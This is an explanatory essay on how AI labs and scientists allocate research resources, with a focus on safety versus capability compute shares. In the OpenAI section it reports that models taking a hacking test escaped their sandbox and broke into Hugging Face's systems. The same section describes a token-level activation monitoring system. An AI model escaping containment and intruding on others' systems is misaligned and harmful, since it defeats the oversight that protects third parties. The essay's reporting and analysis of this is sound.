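# The psychology of research allocation and how AI labs divide resources between safety and capability work

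## What is being decided, and why study the people who decide?

Research allocation is the division of resources, chiefly money, working time and equipment, among possible lines of research. There is never enough to pursue everything, so someone has to make an *allocation judgement*, a judgement of how much each line should get. Psychologists, economists and science policy researchers have studied how people make these judgements and what distorts them.

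Decisions about how to allocate research resources vary widely in scale. A scientist picks a problem and may spend years on it. A funder, such as a government agency or a foundation, receives many proposals and has money for only a few. An AI company divides its staff and computing power between making its models more capable and making them less dangerous.

These decisions differ in more than scale. The scientist spends her own time and loses years if the problem yields nothing. The funder spends other people's money on other people's ideas. The company spends its own money, but if one of its models does serious damage, much of the harm falls on people who had no say in the budget. A finding about scientists, funders or companies may not apply to the other two.

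*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train, test, study and run AI models. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, includes all of a developer's research, training and inference (running a trained model, for instance to answer customers). *Capability work* is research and engineering meant to make AI models able to do more. *Safety work* is meant to make them less likely to cause harm, and includes *safety evaluation*, which means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Both kinds of work require people and compute. As Tadepalli (2026) explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, researchers need to run experiments to find out whether their ideas for improving a model work, and chips are useful only when someone has an idea worth testing.

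The *safety share* is the fraction of a stated total that goes to safety work, so its meaning depends on that total. The 6% in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) is a share of one company's research and development compute over about a week, not of all the compute the company uses. Labs also use compute to serve customers, so *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that splits its compute among capability research, safety research and customers.

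Capability and safety work are also hard to separate. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably probably makes it safer, but also makes it easier to sell. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count as capability compute anything that improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety, and they acknowledge many edge cases. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to count too much rather than too little. They want a definition that would slow AI progress if a regulator limited the compute it covers, so they consider it worse to miss capability work than to mislabel some harmless work. A lab that sorts its projects by what its staff intend could easily report a higher safety share than an outsider who sorts them by their effects.

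According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Anthropic gives two reasons for looking at compute. It shows where developers are putting their effort, and outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs. Both reasons seem right. But a log of chip-hours doesn't record why anyone chose a particular split between safety and capability work, so understanding the choice requires studying the people who make it.

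### The psychology of science

The field that ought to help is the *psychology of science*, which uses the methods of psychology to study how scientists think, feel and behave. Gregory Feist, one of its main organisers, defines it as "the scientific study of scientific thought and behavior" (quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *A New Discipline Emerges*). He interprets this broadly, including infants working out how the world behaves and adults who believe in pseudoscience.

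Feist and Michael Gorman sorted research on the psychology of science into five branches in a 1998 review, and Mousavi, Hafezi and Ahmadi (2023) use the same five in *Examining psychology of science as a potential contributor to science policy*. Biological psychologists look for inherited sources of scientific talent. Developmental psychologists follow scientists through life, and find that output usually peaks in the late thirties or early forties. Cognitive psychologists study reasoning, such as how a scientist weighs a theory or draws an analogy. Personality psychologists compare scientists with other people, and eminent scientists with less eminent ones. Social psychologists study interactions between scientists, including teamwork, peer review, citation and the reception of new ideas. Feist (2013) counted seven branches in *The psychology of scientific thought and behaviour*, adding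 educational and clinical psychology and renaming the biological branch neuroscientific.

Most of this has little to do with budgets, and some of it is unsurprising. The reviewer of Feist's *The Psychology of Science and the Origins of the Scientific Mind* in *Metapsychology* remarked that results such as "scientists are conscientious" can sound like platitudes. Other results are less obvious. Feist pooled 26 studies and found scientists more conscientious and less open to new experience than other people, but when he pooled 28 studies that compared scientists with one another, the creative ones were less conscientious and more open. A funder who prefers careful, conventional applicants might therefore be selecting against originality, though this is a guess from group averages.

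### Productivity as something with causes

Mousavi and colleagues want policymakers to use this field, and they take resource allocation as their test case. They criticize economics, which they think dominates the subject. In the standard economic account, governments pay for science because knowledge is a public good. A firm that pays for a discovery has trouble stopping others from using it, so private firms fund too little research. Economists took their rule for who should get public money from the sociologist Robert Merton. Scientists race to be first with a discovery because being first brings rewards, and they have to publish to claim it. Publication is what the public is paying for, so priority looks like a good guide to funding. In practice, Mousavi and colleagues say, this means that "those who produce more receive more."

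Mousavi and colleagues reply that a scientist's productivity depends on her biology and upbringing, her cognitive abilities, her personality and the people around her. Even a policymaker who wants only more output, and whose only tool is money, can therefore do more than give the strongest groups extra funding. She could pay for a campaign against the idea that mathematics is for men, or subsidise films like *A Beautiful Mind* that give teenagers a mathematician to admire. She could also fund programmes that make scientists more aware of their own thinking, or have employers consider personality as well as grades. Mousavi and colleagues call the economic approach "posterior" because it rewards output once it exists, and they want to add an "anterior" approach that works on the causes. They also blame the posterior approach for a Matthew effect, in which those who already have resources attract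 more and science becomes less varied.

The central point is sound. If output has causes, a funder who looks only at past output will miss people who would have produced a great deal with a little help. But Mousavi and colleagues offer a programme for research. They do not estimate how much science a subsidised film would buy compared with an ordinary grant, and without such an estimate a policymaker can't choose between the two. Their only new data are a count of publications from 2010 to 2019 with "psychology of science" in the title. They found 32, including ten books, but this measures only how often people used the label. They are also a little hard on the economists, since Merton's race for priority is itself a theory of what drives scientists. Their claim that the field has no society or journal of its own was out of date. Feist named an international society with regular conferences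 in 2013, and his San Jose State University profile lists him as founding editor of a journal for the field.

A bigger gap for anyone interested in allocation is that nearly all the psychology in the paper concerns the people who *receive* money. The paper offers advice to the officials who hand it out but doesn't consider how their own biases, moods or career concerns might affect their decisions. Mousavi and colleagues also leave out scientists in industry, a group that includes many people at AI labs, on the ground that psychologists had done little research on them. Some relevant work did exist, since Feist and Gorman's 2012 *Handbook of the Psychology of Science* had chapters on scientists' heuristics and biases, technological invention and research groups. None of those topics is quite the same as how a company sets its research budget, so the exclusion was honest, and the case for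 applying psychology to AI labs therefore needs evidence from elsewhere.

### Are trained people any different?

Philosophers of science have often written as if scientific training protected people from ordinary errors of judgement. Hasok Chang complains, in a passage that appears in *Confirmation Bias and Organized Skepticism*, that they present the scientist as "a ghostly being that just has degrees of belief".

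The pharmacologist Dingledine (2018) ran a small test of that hope at Emory University's medical school, reported in *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* He first asked colleagues what made their research difficult. They mentioned supervisors who lose touch with a project, controls that are hard to identify, and perverse publishing incentives, but nobody mentioned bias. He then gave out questions that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had asked students about 45 years earlier, and 44 researchers, from technicians to faculty, answered.

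One question was which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, has more days when over 60% of the babies are boys. The smaller hospital has about twice as many, because percentages vary more in small samples. Eighteen of the 44 got this right, and most of the others thought the hospitals would be about equal. In another question, people heard that the counties with the *lowest* rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural and sparsely populated, and were asked what they made of it. Many credited better diet, less stress or healthier living. A separate group heard the same about the counties with the *highest* rates, and they blamed poor access to health care and contaminated groundwater. Both statements are true, because rates vary more in small populations. Only a few people in the low-rate group gave this explanation.

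Dingledine had expected scientists to do better than the students, and concluded that he was wrong. That may be slightly too pessimistic, since 41% of his scientists solved the hospital problem, compared with 20% of the original students, though he warns that his sample was too small to make much of the difference. His subjects were volunteers at one medical school, answering puzzles with nothing at stake. The result is decent evidence that scientists make these errors too, but it doesn't show how much research money is misspent as a result. A reviewer who trusts a tiny pilot study as much as a large trial could easily fund the wrong things.

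The people who decide are also short of time. *Limited attention* is the inability to consider every option and fact, so that some get no weight. Hope, Downey and colleagues (2022) note in *A Computational Inflection for Scientific Discovery* that the biomedical index PubMed alone grows by more than a million papers a year, while the capacity of the human mind stays the same. They treat choosing a research direction as a decision like any other, influenced by personal taste, guesses about feasibility and appetite for risk. Their main purpose is to propose software that would help, and they rely on other people's research on the biases.

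### Four explanations of one poor choice

Research money can go to the wrong place for reasons other than bias, as a hypothetical case shows.

A lab director has $1 million, enough for one project. Project A would make the lab's model better at writing code and bring in $3 million. Project B would test the model for a hidden fault that would cause $50 million of damage if nobody found it. The test would certainly find the fault if it exists, and the repair would be free. Somebody with all the evidence would put the chance of the fault at 10%, which makes Project B worth 10% of $50 million, or $5 million. The director funds Project A, even though Project B is the better choice whenever the chance of the fault is above 6%.

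| Explanation | Chance of the fault, in her view | Damage she counts | What Project B is worth to her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incentives | 10% | $10 million | $1 million |
| Sincere mistake | 2% | $50 million | $1 million |
| Bias | 4% | $50 million | $2 million |
| Noise | 5% today, 15% last week | $50 million | $2.5 million today, $7.5 million last week |

Incentives can lead a director to accept a risk she fully understands, if her company would pay for only a fifth of the damage and strangers would bear the rest. She has made no error from the company's point of view. A course on cognitive bias would therefore not change her choice, but a law that made the company pay for all the damage would.

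If the mistake is sincere, she counts the whole $50 million but relies on a careful report that used poor data and put the chance at 2%. She would have believed 20% just as readily, so she needs better information.

*Bias* is an error in judgement that goes in the same direction across cases. Here the director has all the evidence and still arrives at 4%, perhaps because Project A was her idea. That would be *motivated reasoning*, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. It is a bias because her estimate is too low again next year, when another test competes with another of her favourites. But a bias doesn't need a motive. Dingledine's respondents had nothing to gain from misjudging births in an imaginary town, and most of them still underrated the effect of sample size.

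*Noise* is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. The director's estimates average 10%, which is correct, but they vary from day to day, and her estimate was wrong on the day of the budget meeting. Averaging several independent estimates would help her a lot, but it would do little for a biased director whose colleagues all shared her bias.

These overlap in real cases. A bonus tied to Project A is an incentive, but it also gives the director a reason to want the fault to be unlikely, which may distort her estimate. Limited attention can cause an honest one-off mistake if she doesn't read the crucial report, or a bias if the reports she leaves unread are always the awkward ones.

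### Why a bad-looking outcome does not prove a bias

In every row of the table, the lab's accounts show a million dollars for Project A, so an outsider can't tell from them which row applies.

The outsider may not even be looking at a poor decision, because the standard he judges it by can be mistaken. If the evidence had really put the chance of the fault at 4%, Project B would have been worth $2 million and Project A would have been the right choice. The fault would still turn up one time in 25, and the director would then look negligent. The outsider may also have the damage wrong. If it would be $20 million, Project B is again worth only $2 million at a 10% chance.

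A long run of similar outcomes is better evidence of bias than a single one, but it can also mislead. Suppose a director considers ten safety projects like Project B, all of which deserve funding. If her estimates are noisy but unbiased, she will turn some of them down. She can't make the opposite error of funding an undeserving safety project, because there are none on the list. Her record will therefore look biased against safety even though her estimates are not. To show bias, one has to compare her estimates with what the evidence supported at the time, over a number of cases.

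Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by changing one thing at a time. They can test whether the choice changes when the company is liable for more of the damage, or when the director has the missing data. They can also ask people with no stake in Project A to read the same file, or ask several directors separately about the same case and see how much their answers differ. Without such evidence, "bias" is often just a name for a decision one dislikes, and people readily use it in the politicised disputes over research that *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes.

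Incentives are a plausible explanation for how AI labs divide their resources. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic writes that it would expect its figures, including its division of compute, to shift if developers coordinated on slowing down. If so, part of the present division is a response to competitors, and it could change without anybody at the company thinking differently about the risk. But a company would presumably rather attribute its choices to its competitors than to its own poor judgement, so its forecast can't rule out bias.

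## How do AI labs divide compute and staff between safety and capability?

Anthropic appears to be the only leading AI lab that has published the share of its compute that goes to safety, and its figure covers a single week. OpenAI has published the cost of one safety measure. The other estimates come from outsiders, who counted publications and jobs or used financial filings. Most of these figures are percentages, but they are hard to compare because nearly every one has a different denominator.

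### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that safety research used about 6% of its AI research and development (R&D) compute between 13 and 20 July. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that Anthropic calls this figure conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capability, as well as a separate pool of compute for safety classifiers, which are models that detect misuse.

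IT之家 also reports that safety's share of AI-driven R&D, the research that Anthropic's own AI carries out, is about 12%. If so, safety's share of the company's other research must be below 6%. But EconoTimes interprets the 12% as the share of all R&D compute that AI-driven work used, so it is probably best not to rely on this number.

A week is a short sample, so a large training run starting on 12 July would have lowered the safety share even if nobody had cut a safety project. Anthropic describes its measurements as prototypes and plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor them from inside the company.

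Anthropic also points out that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training (training the most capable models), so a share of compute is a poor guide to total effort. This argument has some merit, since a researcher who spends a month reading a model's transcripts for signs of deception uses very little compute. Whether it explains a share as low as 6% depends on what the other 94% is used for.

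### Experiments and final training runs

Denain and Wu (2026) of Epoch AI estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent only 9.6% of its 2024 R&D compute spending, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion, on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments at various scales, basic research, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released.

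Denain and Wu then looked for the same pattern at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Neither company disclosed what its final runs cost, so Denain and Wu estimated this from the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that each run needed:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

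Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves in practice. At 25% utilisation, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second needs about 3.4 million chip-hours, which cost about $6.7 million at $2 each.

This method puts final runs at 12.3% of Z.ai's R&D compute spending and 22.6% of MiniMax's, but the estimates are very uncertain. Hailuo 02, a MiniMax video model, may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train, and without the Hailuo models MiniMax's share drops to about 12%. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs and waiting.

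These figures make Anthropic's explanation less convincing, at least if "frontier training" means final runs. If final runs took 10% of Anthropic's R&D compute, leaving them out of the total would raise the safety share from 6% to 6 ÷ 90, or 6.7%. At MiniMax's 22.6%, the share would still rise only to 7.8%. Anthropic could fairly reply that large experiments and unreleased models are frontier training too, and that its own split in 2026 may be very different from OpenAI's in 2024. But if the pattern holds, safety researchers are competing for chips mostly with capability experiments rather than final runs. A lab makes a small allocation judgement for each of its thousands of experiments, and a slight bias in those judgements could add up to a large difference that nobody decided on.

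### OpenAI's 20%

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had slowed some of its training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company gives two developments as background. In July, OpenAI models taking a test of their hacking skills escaped their sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. In early August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

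*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after that, while smaller training jobs and evaluations went ahead. The pause was therefore narrower than some headlines implied. Anthropic said at the time that it saw no need to slow down.

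OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, as *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (财联社, 2026) describes. In the new system, classifiers read a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They send anything odd to an automated investigator, which should raise an alarm within 30 minutes. If a person or model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system immediately alerts the safety, security and research teams.

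All this checking adds about 20% to compute. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, writes that this is 20% of the inference compute that OpenAI monitors, and that the increase varies a good deal between tasks. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of inference, because the model has to produce many attempts before training can reward the good ones.

So this figure doesn't mean that OpenAI spends 20% of its compute on safety. Suppose a lab has 100 units of research compute and monitors 40 of them. The monitoring adds 8 units, which is 7.4% of the new total (8 ÷ 108). Even if the lab monitored all 100 units, the share would be 16.7% (20 ÷ 120). The figure is also unrelated to the 20% of its compute that OpenAI pledged to safety research in 2023, and it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 6%, which excludes classifiers.

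Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, describes the slowdown as a shift of resources towards safety. 刘 reports that some online commenters suspected it was marketing or an excuse for a training run that was going badly, and adds that outsiders would have trouble telling the difference. OpenAI had financial reasons not to slow down, since its revenue was growing more slowly than investors wanted and its operating loss had risen to $12.3 billion in the second quarter. That makes a purely cosmetic pause less likely, though a struggling company also has more use for a good excuse. OpenAI changed its plans within weeks of an embarrassing incident and a worrying test result. It may have learned something new about the risk or found a known risk harder to ignore.

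### Counting publications and people

Most labs do not release figures on how they divide compute and staff, but one can count what they publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A Gemini model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company over time.

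The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. The fall surprised Finke, since Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. He concluded that the reputation mostly dates from around 2023, but he also said the share might have fallen because the people who build Anthropic's products had started to publish more.

The safety shares in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* may well reflect what labs publish and which sources were searched more than how labs divide their research. When Finke cross-posted the piece to a forum, one reader pointed out that much of Anthropic's safety work appears only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched. Another objected that labs rarely publish research that would improve their best models, so the count misses most capability work. DeepMind also publishes a lot of ordinary science,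 which makes its safety share look smaller than it would if the count covered only language models.

The sample is small too. OpenAI's 59 posts span ten years, about six a year, so reclassifying one post could move a typical year's share by 17 percentage points. Finke acknowledges these limits and calls his result an accurate measurement of something with a dubious connection to what he wanted to know. That seems about right, because the count is decent evidence of what labs choose to show the public but weak evidence of how they divide their resources.

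Headcounts avoid the publication problem. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated in March that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people, but the estimate doesn't show what share of staff they make up. She also called investment in safety roles a rounding error compared with the money going into more powerful systems. But much of that money pays for chips, and spending on nearly any group of employees looks small next to spending on chips. Comparing safety researchers with capability researchers would be more informative.

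Job titles complicate any such comparison. An engineer who spends two days a week on monitoring may not have "safety" in her title, while a member of a safety team may spend months preparing a product for release. Headcounts are also becoming less informative as AI does more of the research, since a safety team of ten people with a thousand AI agents may have as much capacity as a team of fifty with none. IT之家 reports that Anthropic estimates its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

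### One lab, six safety shares

Larsen and Dean's illustrative breakdown of a lab's compute helps show how much safety's share depends on the total it is measured against. Out of every 100 units, 64 go to capability R&D, 4 to other R&D, 4 to classifiers that check for misuse and 19 to serving customers. Another 2 units serve customers but also feed back into training, and 7 are idle. Suppose that all the "other R&D" is safety research. The breakdown doesn't cover staff, so suppose also that the lab employs 2,000 people, including 600 researchers, 90 of whom work on safety.

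| Counted as safety | Denominator | Safety share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety research (4 units) | All compute (100 units) | 4% |
| Safety research (4 units) | Research compute (68 units) | 5.9% |
| Safety research and classifiers (8 units) | All compute (100 units) | 8% |
| Safety research and classifiers (8 units) | Research compute and classifiers (72 units) | 11.1% |
| Safety researchers (90 people) | All staff (2,000 people) | 4.5% |
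| Safety researchers (90 people) | Research staff (600 people) | 15% |

Every row describes the same lab on the same day, so a critic could honestly report 4% and the lab's press office 15%.

Safety's share of compute can also change when safety work has not, because the total it is measured against has changed. If the lab gains customers and buys 50 more units of compute to serve them, safety research falls from 4% to 2.7% of all compute but stays at 5.9% of research compute. The share of research compute is the better measure of research priorities, because the lab has not taken any chips away from safety research.

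### Work that makes a model both safer and more useful

The numerator is a bigger problem than the denominator. If 10 of the lab's 64 capability units go to work that also makes its models safer, counting all 10 as safety work raises the safety share of research compute from 5.9% to 20.6% (14 ÷ 68). Splitting them evenly between safety and capability gives 13.2%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of work that is hard to classify as either safety or capability. People compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers concerned about safety did much to develop the method, but it also helped turn language models into products that people would pay for.

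OpenAI's monitoring is harder to classify. It is meant to catch dangerous behaviour, so it is safety work by any ordinary definition. But OpenAI had stopped training partly because its monitoring wasn't good enough, so better monitoring also allows it to train more capable models. One could reasonably count the extra compute as spending on either safety or capability.

Safety evaluation is also hard to classify as safety or capability work. Researchers can use a test of hacking skill both to detect danger and to measure how well their capability training has worked. In the Hugging Face case the test led to the harm, so an outsider who sorts work by its effects might not call it safety work at all.

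Anthropic, like Larsen and Dean, classifies work that affects both safety and capability as capability work. Westover and Sheffield point out that the simplest definition would go further and treat everything an AI company does as capability work. They reject it partly because companies should be free to spend their remaining compute on safety. They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. Excluding those activities makes sense for a limit on compute, but it would be a bad way to measure safety effort because it would leave out work such as a researcher spending a month reading transcripts.

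One reader of Finke's count objected that none of the labs does any safety work that could prevent the worst outcomes, which would make the true safety share zero under every denominator. Few researchers would go that far, but people can agree on where every chip-hour went and still disagree about the safety share because they disagree about which work improves safety.

### Who decides, and what the labs do not disclose

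Very little is public about who sets the split. The people who spoke publicly about OpenAI's August pause were all senior executives. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced it and said the company would act if it felt that capabilities were getting ahead of safety. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained the reasoning to reporters, and he and Greg Brockman, the president, also posted about it. They may not be the people who made the decision. OpenAI had in effect made part of it in advance, since the Preparedness Framework already tied stricter safeguards to the Critical level, but executives still had to judge whether Astra might have reached that level.

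That was an emergency, and most allocation is presumably routine. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have said who decides each week whose experiments get chips. It could be an executive, the head of a research group or a committee that reviews requests for compute. It is also unclear whether safety researchers have a protected budget or must compete with capability teams. The little evidence there is comes second-hand. Finke writes that safety researchers he knows at DeepMind seem to find it harder to get resources, or permission to publish, than those at other labs.

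Anthropic has given a percentage for only one week in July, which doesn't show whether the share is rising. No leading lab appears to publish a regular breakdown of its staff between safety and capability work. Outsiders also don't see which safety projects a lab turned down, or what its managers believed about the risks at the time. Records of those decisions and beliefs would be the most useful for anyone looking for bias.

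Even evaluators with privileged access can share only part of what they learn. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That reason is believable, and it would apply equally to a detailed breakdown of compute, which would show competitors which research directions a lab is prioritizing.

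## How do individual scientists choose what to work on?

AI labs disclose little about how they choose between projects, but academic scientists' grants and papers are public, and economists and sociologists have studied them closely. Most of these researchers describe choosing a problem as a trade-off. A scientist weighs the credit she would get for a result against her chance of getting it, which depends on her skill and on who else is trying. She also considers how hard it would be to move to the topic and the value of the work she would drop. On this account, she could follow the crowd or stay too long on an old problem without being biased.

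### Why scientists crowd onto big problems

Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, express this trade as a formula. Suppose an important problem appears and only the first person to solve it gets the credit. A scientist who joins the race can expect:

payoff = (V − xd) × h/H − F

When scientists race to solve a problem of difficulty d, the credit for the solution is V and the cost of getting started is F. A scientist's "scientific capital", h, includes her skill, equipment, money and contacts. Her chance of being first is h/H, where H is the total capital of everyone in the race. Each unit of capital would otherwise produce ordinary work worth x per unit of time. The race lasts d/H on average, so the racers together give up ordinary work worth xd.

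In an example from Bergstrom and colleagues, three linguists could race to decode symbols found in an Australian cave. Alice has 10 units of capital, Bob has 5 and Carol has 4. With V = 20, x = 1, d = 5 and F = 4, the payoff is 15 × h/H − 4. If Alice and Bob race, Alice expects 6 and Bob expects 1. Carol would expect −0.84 if she joined them, so she stays out. A race between Alice and Carol would also be stable, because Bob would lose 0.05 by joining it. Bergstrom and colleagues consider this outcome less likely, because Carol would lose more than Bob from joining by mistake. They prove a general version of this result, in which the strongest scientists enter and everyone else keeps to their usual work.

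This may or may not be good for society, which benefits from an earlier solution regardless of who finds it. Bob has a one-in-three chance of winning, but it comes mostly at Alice's expense. His entry cuts the expected wait only from 0.5 to 0.33 units of time, and Carol's would cut it further to 0.26. Suppose society also pays 4 for each entrant and values future benefits as much as present ones. Bob's entry is then worthwhile only if the solution brings society more than 24 per unit of time, and Carol's only if it brings more than 57. Alice alone may be enough for a puzzle of academic interest, but the benefit of a vaccine during an epidemic could be far above 57, which would justify Carol's entry too.

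Bergstrom and colleagues also show that, contrary to a common belief, publishing partial results doesn't always help scientists solve problems faster. They imagine two microbiologists, Daniela and the less well-equipped Elton, facing a problem with two stages. If they can publish the first stage separately, Elton competes for that credit and then leaves, because he can't expect to gain enough from the second stage to justify working on it. If only a full solution is publishable, he stays to the end. With the numbers in the example, the expected time to a solution is about 2.4 units with sharing and 2.3 without.

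This theoretical model assumes that everyone knows how hard the problem is and how good their rivals are. Real scientists have to guess, and one who overrates herself will join races she ought to avoid. The model also leaves out the quality of the work, but Hill and Stein predict in *Race to the Bottom* that the most promising projects will be the most rushed.

### How often scientists take risks

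Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans measured risk-taking in biomedicine in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013; journal version 2015). In about 6.5 million abstracts, they treated two chemicals as linked if the same abstract involved both. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of links repeated known ones, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals and 1.8% involved a new chemical. The pattern is less extreme when counting papers instead of links. Just over 60% of papers made no new connection, according to *Pressure to 'publish or perish' may discourage innovative research, study suggests* (2015), a release from the University of California, Los Angeles.

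These proportions hardly changed even though the number of possible new links for every known one grew from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists are missing opportunities, even if most of the possible links are worthless. That is plausible, but nobody knows how many of the untried links were worth trying, so the ratio is weak evidence of how much science has lost.

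Novel papers earned more citations in their first three years. Papers that only repeated known links averaged 8.38 citations, those with a new link 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. To see whether the extra citations justify the risk, Foster and colleagues calculated how often a novel project would have to succeed to earn as many citations on average as a repeat project. A new-link project would have to succeed 76% as often as a repeat project (8.38 ÷ 11.00), and a new-chemical project 65% as often. If 90% of repeat projects lead to a paper, 69% of new-link projects and 58% of new-chemical projects would have to do so.

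Foster and colleagues think that novel projects fail often enough to make caution the better strategy for anyone who wants citations. But this conclusion depends on a guess about the failure rate, because their database contains only published papers. Three years is also a short time to judge a surprising result. If readers are slow to recognise its value, the reward for novelty is higher than these averages.

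Scientists may take more risks than citations justify. Foster and colleagues suggest that some do so in the hope of winning fame. They examined 241,176 papers by winners of 137 scientific prizes and found that the winners introduced new chemicals more often than other scientists. But scientists who overestimated their chances of success would also take more risks than citations justify. Studying prize winners can't show which explanation is right, because they are the scientists whose risky work succeeded.

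Individual caution can slow a field's progress, whatever the motive. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) describes a companion study that compared thousands of simulated search strategies. The efficient strategies involved more risk as a field matured, but real scientists became more conservative and concentrated on chemicals that others had already studied heavily.

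### What it costs to change topic

Funders can pay scientists to change topics. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest single funder of biomedical research, does this through targeted competitions, which typically set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these competitions to estimate how much money it takes. Myers measured how closely each competition matched a scientist's earlier papers, then looked at who applied. When a scientist enters a generous competition far from her earlier work, her choice gives some evidence of how much money makes up for the distance, after adjusting for the number of rivals she expects.

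It takes a lot of money to get scientists to change topics. Scientists were indifferent between a fourfold increase in grant money and a project one standard deviation closer to their past work. In a 2018 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated the equivalent amount at an extra $1 million a year.

One standard deviation is a small change in research topic. The online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a close next project, and testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be an average one. These two projects are one standard deviation apart. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that for a larger change of 30%, scientists would want about $4 million, much more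 than any common NIH grant provides.

Targeted grants have some effect on the scientists who win them. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years.

Scientists may have reasons other than stubbornness for staying with their subject. A single piece of laboratory equipment can cost over $100,000, and years of specialised training are worth less in a new area. Scientists may also just like their subject, or have trouble seeing the promise of an unfamiliar one. Myers's estimate combines all of these reasons. It may also be somewhat high, because NIH staff often use targeted competitions to fill gaps in their portfolio, and a topic may be neglected because scientists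 find it unattractive. The competitions may still be worthwhile for the funder, since Myers found that they may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the extra cost.

Funders can also try to encourage risk by changing the terms of a grant. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, lengthened its grants from five years to seven partly for this reason. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) surveyed professors at about 150 American universities. They offered each professor an imaginary grant of random size and length and asked how it would change her research. Longer grants made professors more willing to pursue risky projects, but only if they had tenure. A likely reason is that professors without tenure may lose their jobs before a longer grant ends.

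A realistic change in a grant's size or length, of about 15–30%, altered the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Professors also cared much more about money than time. On average, they would give up only about $50,000 to make a grant last another year. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design affects who applies more than what the winners do. The professors were answering questions about hypothetical grants, so their behaviour with real ones could differ.

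### Searching where the data are

In science, the *streetlight effect* means studying whatever already has data. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. *Streetlight Effects* (Khurana, 2023) treats it as a psychological bias, but *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) argues that perfectly rational people would do it too.

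They tested this in an online experiment with 180 participants. Groups of five faced five mountains, each hiding a gem, and every player chose a mountain twice. Each mountain had a 60% chance of hiding a topaz, 20% a ruby and 20% a diamond. Players took turns and could see which mountains the others had chosen. After the first choice, everyone saw the gems in the chosen mountains, so they could all move to the best one. Players who chose the same mountain each received the full value of its gem. In some rounds, the players learned at the start what one of the mountains contained.

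In one version, a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11, and an unknown mountain was worth 4 on average. Suppose everyone knows where a ruby is. A player who takes it twice earns 12. If she alone explores first, she earns 4 on average, and then 11 if she found a diamond or 6 if she returns to the ruby. Her total averages 11, so she should stay with the ruby.

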